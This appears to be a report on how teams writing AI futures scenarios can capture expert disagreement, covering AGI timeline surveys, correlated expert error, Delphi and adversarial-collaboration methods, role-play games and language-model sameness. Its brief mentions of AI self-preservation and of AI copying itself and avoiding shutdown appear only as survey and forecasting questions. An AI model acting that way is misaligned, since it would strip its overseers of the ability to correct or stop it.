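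The sample has limits too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. Over roughly that period, AI's time horizon for software tasks rose from minutes to hours, according to the METR figures that the British office cites.

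### How much of the spread is disagreement

The dates in the table summarise the whole group's forecasts, so they reveal little about how individual forecasts differ. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The combined curve no longer shows how much of its width comes from disagreement among researchers. AI Impacts says in its summary of the 2023 results that individuals "disagreed a lot".

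The survey's best-known question asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) re-examined the answers that 1,321 researchers gave in 2023. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points.

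For a yes-or-no outcome with a mean of 16.2%, the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838, or about 0.136. The variance between researchers is 0.23², or about 0.053. Disagreement between researchers therefore accounts for about 39% of the group's uncertainty, and doubt within each researcher accounts for the rest. Reporting only the 16% average hides both the disagreement and the doubt. In the 2024 round, the mean was 18.3%, the median had risen to 10%, and a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

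Even people who lean clearly toward one outcome tend to allow for others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

One person's uncertainty about dates can be wide enough to support several scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of office-type jobs arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 50% chance that AI would then take less than ten years to take over half of that work. A drafting group that recorded only "2034" from an interview with him would lose the 18-year range between his 25% and 75% dates. The OECD's interviewers avoided this problem by asking what each expert could not rule out.

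The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel that can track both kinds of uncertainty over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public, planned to run for three years. In the early results, which the institute presents in *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed.

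In 2025, the panel's experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more and another quarter at around 30% or less. The median expert predicted that AI would have a large effect, comparable to a "technology of the century", but this median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed about what AI would be able to do. A scenario team that used only the median would miss most of the information in the panel's answers.

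The institute also had to correct its first account of the panel after a reader found an error involving a question that asked members to predict how other people would judge AI progress. Such questions allow scoring when no plain fact will settle the matter. But a member who privately expects very fast progress might still predict, correctly, that most colleagues will call it moderate. If everyone answers this way, the answers will cluster even though the members' own opinions have not changed. A ministry that wants a wide range of views should ask experts what they think will happen, and ask separately how they expect their colleagues to judge it.

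### Whether outlooks form camps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. The 111 who responded (about 10%) rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field found two outlooks among participants. Those who thought people overstate the risk of catastrophe also tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, combines the beliefs that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

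This finding shows which statements go together, not whether people fall into two groups. Height and weight also go together, yet there are people of every size between small and big. The averages don't show whether there are two groups either. On whether future AI systems will be mere tools, the mean was 3.06 and the standard deviation 1.07. Two equal groups at 2 and 4 would produce nearly those figures, and so would a single group spread around 3.

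Many participants seem to mix views from opposite outlooks. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. To show that participants fall into camps, a study would have to group them by some of their answers and check whether the groups predict the remaining answers better than a single scale of how worried they are.

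Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophe may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement, but the evidence is weak. It includes a question about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with this idea had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people tend to read about what worries them.

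The survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random, ranging from an argument by Stuart Russell to a news article that never mentioned extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the hope that a good briefing will bring experts together.

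A survey of 350 foreign policy experts, published in July 2026, shows a clearer split. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 46% expect only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expect dozens of states and other actors to be able to do so. The two shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how many respondents were near the middle, and readers have to rely on the Council's statement that few were.

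The Council thinks the two groups probably have different theories of AI progress. If better AI keeps requiring more computing power, only a few rich companies and states will be able to afford it, but many more will if new algorithms or chips make advanced AI small and cheap. This distinction helps scenario builders because it gives each future a cause as well as an outcome. A trade ministry could test a chip export control against both futures and would probably find it far more useful in the first. However, the respondents' expertise is in states and treaties, so their views on algorithms deserve less weight than their views on governance.

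The experts mostly agreed on governance. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that courts, regulators and other domestic institutions would keep up with AI. A drafting team might therefore leave out every cooperative future, as the first British set more or less did. The team could not then test whether a government was ready to take part if a serious accident suddenly made a treaty possible, and over 70% of the experts saw such an accident as the most likely trigger for change.

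Some experts refuse to give a number. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes three mathematics professors who put the risk at 60–80%, others who thought it was low, and a group who said far too little was known to estimate it. An average has to leave out this last group, but a set of scenarios can reflect the deep uncertainty they describe.

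The most serious attempt to resolve experts' disagreements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Kauk puts the gap in their estimates at roughly tenfold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports only a single figure from the tournament, about a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. A scenario writer who read only that figure would not know that the groups disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's later attempt with 22 people who disagreed.

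### Why agreement can carry little information

When experts agree, their number matters less than one might expect. Each expert's error may have a personal part and a part that all of them share, perhaps because they learned from the same chart. Averaging many answers cancels most of the personal errors, since some people guess too early and others too late, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

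Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error and r the correlation between the errors of any two experts. The average of n experts then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m experts with unrelated errors would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for its first set of scenarios. With n = 70 and r = 0.3, the formula gives an effective number of 70/21.7, or about 3. The nine experts whom the OECD interviewed would count as 2.6, so the other 61 add very little. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here, so even the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts round would count as only slightly more than the 70.

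The 0.3 is an illustration. Nobody can measure r for the arrival of AGI yet, because nobody knows how wrong each expert is. The 70 would count as about 9 if r were 0.1, and fewer than 2 if it were 0.6. The formula also assumes that all pairs of experts are equally alike, which is never quite true.

Recruiting from more than one profession can reduce the effect of shared errors. Suppose a panel has 35 AI researchers and 35 historians of technology, and that errors correlate at 0.3 within each profession but not between them. Each group is then equivalent to 3.1 independent experts, and the whole panel to 6.2. Under these assumptions, replacing half of an all-AI-researcher panel with historians helps more than adding a thousand AI researchers. The true gain would be smaller because the two professions share some sources of information, such as newspapers.

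Experts on a panel can disagree widely and still share an error. If they give dates between 2035 and 2065 and the system arrives in 2029, their answers span 30 years and are all too late. The spread reflects only the errors that differ between members, and the shared error can't be seen until the event happens, so a scenario builder who sees a wide spread could reasonably think the range is covered when it isn't.

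Sarma and colleagues give some reason to think the shared part is large. They conclude that AGI forecasting relies on "a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives", and they want econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex-systems researchers to join in. They concentrate on four methods: expert surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolating past trends.

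This verdict is the judgement of four researchers, who did not search the literature systematically. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, which the researchers checked and revised. The review has some of the narrowness it describes, because the researchers largely assume that investment and progress will continue. They say they do not develop a scenario of long stagnation in detail.

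The review also treats its methods as more independent than they probably are. Surveys, prediction platforms and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger when independent methods agree. But people who bet on prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and the review notes that they often change their forecasts after a major product launch. If researchers, bettors and modellers all revise their forecasts because of the same impressive chatbot, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

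The strongest convergence is among language models. Kauk put the AI Impacts question about human extinction or lasting loss of power to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. By the calculation used above for the researchers, disagreement makes up about 2% of the models' total variance, compared with 39% for the humans. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations.

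The models learned from much the same text, including published polls, and Kauk concludes that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. An overworked drafting team could easily ask five chatbots the same question and take their agreement as a second opinion, even though the answers would mostly be an average of what people had already written.

### When agreement reflects good evidence

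One objection is that experts may agree because they are right. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse, and their reliance on the same textbooks is no reason to discount them, because the textbooks are correct. The formula allows for this, since r measures the share of the error that experts have in common, not the size of the error. If σ² is tiny, even three experts' worth of information is enough. Agreement about AI could also rest on good evidence, in which case a scenario builder who included a dissenting view on every question would produce scenarios that contradict that evidence.

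Asking each expert alone, before any of them sees a briefing or hears the others' answers, can help tell the two cases apart, especially if they give reasons as well as dates. A ministry could, for example, divide 20 experts at random into two groups and show only one group METR's chart of time horizons. If only that group settles on 2030, the agreement depends on the chart. If the other group also settles on 2030, and its members cite things as different as sales figures, laboratory experience and the history of electrification, the agreement rests on broader evidence.

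An obvious weakness of the experiment is that most AI experts have already seen the chart. It is easier to find people outside the field who haven't, but they know less about AI. Even if the agreement turned out to depend wholly on one chart, that chart might still be right.

Track records can help test whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. If experts give ranges that they consider 80% likely to contain the answer, about 80% of the answers should fall inside them. A group that agrees closely and passes this test on earlier questions has earned some trust. If the answers keep falling outside the group's ranges, and always on the early side, its members probably share a mistake. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecasting platform Metaculus has a good record on settled questions, but that no one has a record on AGI because no forecast of its arrival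 has been settled yet. Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to AGI.

Scoring forecasts of nearer milestones is a partial substitute for scoring long-range ones. In 2023, participants in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 50% chance that several milestones would be feasible for AI by 2028, including building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model. Scoring these answers would show which groups of researchers tend to forecast milestones too early or too late. A ministry could then ask the people with the best scores about 2035, though this assumes that people who forecast technical milestones well will also forecast changes in the labour market well.

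Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, conducted fourteen months apart, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts also widened its sample from researchers at two publication venues to six, which may explain part of the change. But if most of it came from researchers changing their minds, thousands of them were surprised in the same direction at once, as one would expect if they had shared a large error.

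### Which groups converge, and on what

AI experts as a whole do not converge on a narrow set of futures, and some disagree about what AI can already do. In October 2026 the trade publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of mental tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and 4% thought it impossible, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small and its sample may be unrepresentative, but respondents given the same definition disagreed about whether AGI already exists, so they cannot share one timeline for it.

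Where AI experts agree, they tend to agree in general terms. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe without further action. When asked for their top three concerns, only 26.8% of the experts included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, according to IDM. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts shared some priorities, but no risk had majority support after three rounds of anonymous discussion.

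The experts also disagree on what to do. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. Scenarios that all ended in the same recommendation would suit only some of them.

Particular communities converge more, though on attitudes rather than dates. The safety researchers in Field's survey rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks at an average of 1.57 out of 5, so most of them must have disagreed. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. However, there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from the summer AI safety fellowship that supported the survey, whose participants are unlikely to think the subject is overblown.

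An older survey shows how such a group can skew a result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses a poll from 2012 and 2013 that is still widely cited. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 came from a list of the most cited authors in AI. The conference attendees were also the most likely to reply. Anyone who reads "experts expect" in a summary of such a poll should check which experts answered and how many of those invited did not.

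The heads of the leading AI companies form another community with its own outlook. According to Portfolio, they expect much more progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. A scenario builder therefore can't assume that one person from each company or university will cover the views held there.

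None of these surveys sampled the people who write official scenarios as a group, so the evidence about them comes from their publications. In some respects they converge more than the experts do, as the overlap between the British and OECD sets shows. But this overlap reflects how a few small teams worked and isn't evidence that the wider field agrees. The scenarios also cover a wider range than a consensus would require, since the OECD set runs from a complete stall to superintelligence.

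Their choice of experts could still leave gaps that aren't visible in either set. None of the OECD's nine interviewees worked for a company that builds the leading systems, and employees of those companies are probably also the group that AI Impacts covers least well. If these employees see fast progress earlier than everyone else, both sources will reflect it late. If they are just too enthusiastic about their own products, leaving them out did little harm. A new team can't know in advance which is true, so it has good reason to interview some of them and record their answers separately.

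## Bringing different views into the work

A team that writes AI scenarios can avoid leaving out views by listing the views first and then looking for people who hold them. Teams usually start by inviting whichever respected experts are free. These experts often know one another, and the team learns only afterwards which views are missing.

### Positions before names

Suppose a labour ministry wants scenarios for 2035. Its team could begin with the futures that the British, OECD and think-tank sets cover thinly or leave out, and work back to the people who might describe them. This list is only an illustration:

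| Position | What the set may lack without it | Where to look for someone who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies will soon automate their own research | Very fast progress before 2029 | Staff of the leading developers |
| Progress will stop abruptly at a high level | A stall after governments have already paid for more | Chip engineers, sceptical investors |
| Capable AI will spread slowly | Banks and hospitals that decline to use it | Insurers, hospital managers, historians of technology |
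| AI will outdo people and still obey its operators | Disputes over who those operators are | Competition lawyers, political theorists |
| Mediocre AI in wide use will do serious harm | Damage without any breakthrough | Fraud investigators, welfare advisers |

The team should find two people for each row if it can, since one person's view may not be typical. It also has to check that they hold the position, because a profession is a poor guide to what someone believes. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 near-term questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk and found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, so a panel with equal numbers of each would have looked balanced but still underestimated it.

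A panel chosen like this can't show how common a view is. If two of its twelve members expect a stall, that is because the team invited two people who do. Finding out what share of researchers expect a stall requires a survey.

### Private answers and a record of dissent

Each person should answer alone, before any briefing or meeting. On each critical uncertainty, the team asks for a low value, a high value and a best guess, in that order, because people who begin with a best guess may just add a few years on either side. The team also has to define "low", or one person will give a bad case and another the worst case imaginable. For a date, "low" could mean that the respondent sees only a one in ten chance of an earlier one.

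People's reasons for a forecast matter as much as the numbers they give. Two people might both say that AI won't do most remote work until 2045, one because she expects a long shortage of chips and the other because he thinks no insurer will cover an AI system's mistakes before then. If only the dates are recorded, the two answers look the same, but they belong in different scenarios. A new chip factory could bring the date forward by years in the first scenario but would change very little in the second.

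When the answers are in, the team writes down every minority view with its reason. Next to each, it names the scenario that includes the view or explains why none does, much as the Centre for Future Generations gave reasons for the combinations it rejected. If eleven of twelve respondents expect American and Chinese companies to stay in front and one expects a Gulf state to buy its way into the lead, averaging would erase her answer, but a written record keeps it for the team to address. If the record is still empty after a dozen interviews, the team probably chose people who agree or failed to ask them about anything contentious.

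### Delphi studies that keep groups apart

In a standard Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, over two or more rounds. Organisers often hope the answers will converge, but that goal doesn't suit a scenario team, which needs the differences that convergence removes.

Around 1970 Murray Turoff, an American information scientist, proposed a variant of the Delphi method called the policy Delphi, which aims to draw out the strongest opposing views. A scenario team could run one by collecting positions and arguments in the first round, then sending each participant the best argument against their position, without its author's name. Participants either answer the argument or change their minds, and give a reason in both cases. A panel still split at the end counts as a success.

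In 2003, the Finnish futures researcher Petri Tapio published a method for turning a panel's disagreements into scenarios, which he called the disaggregative policy Delphi. In his study of Finnish transport and its carbon dioxide emissions, respondents saw past figures for a few key variables and extended the curves twice, once for the future they thought probable and once for the future they wanted. They also gave their reasons. Tapio then used cluster analysis to group similar answers and built scenarios from the figures and arguments in the clusters.

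Here is how that could work with six imaginary respondents and two questions about AI:

| Respondent | Year AI can do most remote work | Share of office work AI does in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 80% |
| B | 2029 | 75% |
| C | 2029 | 15% |
| D | 2030 | 10% |
| E | 2043 | 5% |
| F | 2045 | 5% |

The average date is 2034 and the average share is 32%, a combination that none of the six expects. The medians, between 2029 and 2030 for the date and 12.5% for the share, fit only C and D. Clustering gives three scenarios: AI arrives early and spreads fast, arrives early and spreads slowly, or arrives late. The second is easy to miss in a list of dates, where C and D look just like A and B.

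The results of cluster analysis still depend on the organisers' choices. If they ask for two clusters and compare the groups' averages, the raw figures put C and D with E and F. If they first divide each column by its standard deviation, to put both on a common scale, C and D narrowly join A and B instead. The organisers should therefore try several numbers of clusters and scales, and distrust any grouping that depends on one of them. They should also be wary when respondents move towards the median in the second round without offering a new reason, since those respondents may be tired of standing out.

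### Adversarial collaboration

Members of a Delphi panel argue in writing and at a distance. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in its earlier tournament. It also recruited 11 researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the field. It expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%.

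Each participant began by making a forecast. For eight weeks they argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. From roughly 250 ideas, the institute picked 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four into questions on which participants spent about an hour each.

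The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe barely moved, starting at 0.10% and ending at 0.12%. Among the concerned participants, the median started at 25% and dropped by five percentage points. Even the concerned group's change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

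The participants had engaged seriously and could summarise each other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues see as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply hadn't understood each other. But the study treated the two sides differently. The sceptics had to read a series of essays arguing the other side's case, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also recommended some of the concerned participants. The study is therefore better evidence that sceptics can hear the case for concern and stay sceptical than that concerned people can hear the sceptics' case and stay concerned.

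It isn't unusual for participants in adversarial collaborations to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

For a scenario team, the main product is a map of where the two groups part. These are their median answers:

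| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

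The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, and expected people to stay in charge for centuries after that. Some argued that physical abilities would still matter, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. A team that knew only the catastrophe forecasts might assume the sceptics doubted AI would ever be very capable, and misrepresent them with a scenario in which progress stalls. Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the dispute to starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

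The cruxes are harder to use. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event happening by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, her forecast of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is 25%, as it must be if she is consistent. Her forecast would move by about 7.5 points on average, so it is well worth watching whether the event happens.

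One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped for more, but they point out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

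The institute preferred cruxes that matter on average, so it gave little weight to red flags, its term for events that are very unlikely but would greatly change people's minds if they happened. Scenarios do not have to be likely, so a scenario team could ask each side for its red flags and build a scenario around one. The team should stop and rethink the exercise if either side rejects the other's summary of its views, or if neither side can name anything that would change its forecasts.

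### A joint statement by two opposed camps

In April 2025 two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared. *AI 2027* told a story of explosive progress, while "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet had. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground between the two is hard to find. In July, one of them and one of the *AI 2027* writers attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The group tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and was surprised when it could not.

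In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement with 11 points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither writing team, drafted it from conversations with members of both, who then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Its central term is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper.

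All of them expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would look much the same in early 2029. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid gains in capability.

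The points of agreement published in Asterisk often also record where the two sides differ. Both sides expected AI to get high test scores, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought these would reveal little about real jobs, and that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* writers treated some of the same tests as important evidence that AI was getting close to automating AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A scenario team could use the same format, which preserves information that a plain list of shared conclusions would lose.

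The statement also shows why a panel with one person from each camp may not provide breadth. The camps are famous for disagreeing, so a ministry could easily choose its panel this way, and for scenarios that end in 2040 it would work well. But if the scenarios end in early 2029, both guests would probably describe much the same world, and nobody would represent an abrupt stall or strong AGI in 2027. Drafting a joint statement also encourages wording that everyone can sign. If the same text could support two opposite policies, the team has agreed on wording but may not agree on what to expect.

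### Role-play

People who write scenarios alone have to guess how governments and companies will react to one another. In a role-play game, different players decide those reactions. The best-documented series of these games on AI is Intelligence Rising, in which participants play the leaders of states and AI companies over several rounds. They decide how to invest, what to regulate and whom to trust, and facilitators work out the consequences.

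*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The facilitators saw that races between developers often made the game world less stable. Players also reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

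Games are a useful way to explore international agreements, because the British scenarios of 2023 included almost none and most foreign policy experts expect governance to stay fragmented. A team can watch what players offer one another to get a treaty and how someone later cheats on it. Writers can use those moves to build a plausible sequence of events, which cooperative scenarios often lack.

The patterns in these games are weaker evidence about the real world, because they come from facilitators' recollections rather than a controlled experiment, and the people who designed the rules also interpreted the results. If the rules reward whoever builds the strongest AI first, most games will contain a race. When very different groups keep arriving at the same ending, the rules are probably the cause. Players may also behave more recklessly than ministers, since they don't risk losing a real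 election or war. To find out how much the rules matter, a team could change one of them, such as by making AI progress stall halfway through, and play again with similar people.

### Scenarios from the public

Experts know more about AI than most people, but they may know little about how it will affect a call-centre worker or someone disputing a benefits decision. One remedy is to ask members of the public to write scenarios. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, did this online with residents of the European Union. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers and 52 content creators, and report on 119 participants.

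Each participant read a short briefing on what generative AI could and could not do, then wrote a story of about 300 words. The story had to have a setting, characters and a plot, and show how the technology could harm the news environment in the writer's own society in five years' time. The main character was a news consumer, a developer or a content creator, depending on the writer's group. Participants knew that the researchers valued creative, specific, believable and plausible scenarios, and the writers of the best 10% earned a £2 bonus.

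Kieslich and colleagues then sorted the stories by theme and found that the groups brought different perspectives and expected different impacts, so a study of developers alone would have given a narrower picture. For the cost of a survey, a team can get a hundred starting points from people who would not usually sit on an expert panel.

The instructions also narrowed the results. Everyone had to write about harm, so the method could not produce stories about a future that went well. All participants read the same briefing just before writing, and its examples may have turned up in their stories. A government could randomly give half of the writers no briefing and ask half for a good outcome. If the stories mostly repeat the briefing's examples, the team has mostly collected ideas it already had.

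The public's role in the first British set was much smaller. The Government Office for Science, with support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, commissioned the research company Thinks to show the five scenarios to members of the public. The aim was to learn how plausible people found each one, which parts they felt strongly about, and what might lead to a better future. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than capability, and they held government and regulators responsible for the safe use of AI and for protecting jobs. They also found risks easier to imagine than benefits.

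The scenarios may have contributed to that last result, since the office deliberately left out any that were largely favourable. People who have just discussed five troubled futures will naturally find problems easier to imagine. The office says the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked, and the experts it spoke to wanted a large public dialogue to follow.

The office consulted participants after it had chosen its five uncertainties and five scenarios, so they could say how they felt about job losses or open models but could not add to the set. If a nurse had raised a danger that no expert had mentioned, it would have been recorded only as a comment in a chapter on public engagement. A team that wants the public to widen its set of scenarios has to consult people before it chooses the uncertainties, and can still test the drafts on a second group later.

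### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can write fifty scenarios much faster than a panel can, but they may all be much the same. Kauk found that models from different companies give similar answers on existential risk, and there is evidence of the same problem in open-ended writing.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot, many of them for stories or hypothetical scenarios. They had each model they tested answer 100 requests 50 times each. They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

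Switching models helped less than one might hope, because different models often gave similar answers. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

A similarity of 0.8 can only be judged against a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Answers to the same request look alike partly because they share a subject and a format.

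Part of the effect remained under this stricter test. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The river still appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team compared the models' answers with people's, so people might mention the river nearly as often.

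One possible remedy is to change how the model picks words. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method meant to allow less likely words without producing nonsense. It reduced the number of near-copies, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because people who rated min-p's output in earlier experiments had not found it more diverse than output from ordinary sampling.

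Rewording the request did more. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor. Two of the strongest told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, or told it to think of what most language models would write and then do something else. They measured variety partly by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers differ. They also had a language model label the main idea in each answer and calculated an effective number of ideas:

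effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. Three equally common ideas count as 3. If eight of ten draft scenarios depend on a sudden breakthrough and the other two each have their own idea, the ten drafts count as only 1.9 ideas.

| Measure | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, 15 models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
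| Most common idea, as a share of answers with a clear idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Answers with no clear idea | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The effective rank of the pooled answers nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose by less than one, which could easily be chance. More of the answers were also impossible to classify. The rewordings clearly made the language more varied and the favourite idea less common, but they may not have added many new ideas. A ministry that measured its drafts only with similarity software could conclude that its set was broad even if a sudden breakthrough drove every story, because the wording differed each time.

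These rewordings were tested on metaphors, and a scenario has far more parts that could vary or repeat, so a team should test them on its own task before relying on them. It can generate 50 scenarios with the plain request and 50 with the reworded one, hide which request produced each, and have two people list what causes the outcome in each scenario. If the reworded batch has no more distinct causes than the plain one, any added variety is only in the surface details.

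It is probably safer for people to supply the differences and the model to do the drafting. The team can give the model the dates, reasons and adoption figures from one Delphi cluster at a time and ask for a scenario that follows from them. C and D's combination of early arrival and slow spread would then get its own scenario, even if the model would rarely have chosen it unprompted. Asking the model for scenarios without this input is also useful, because it quickly produces a list of the ideas everyone will think of first. Once the panel members have given their private answers, the team can show them that list and ask what is missing.

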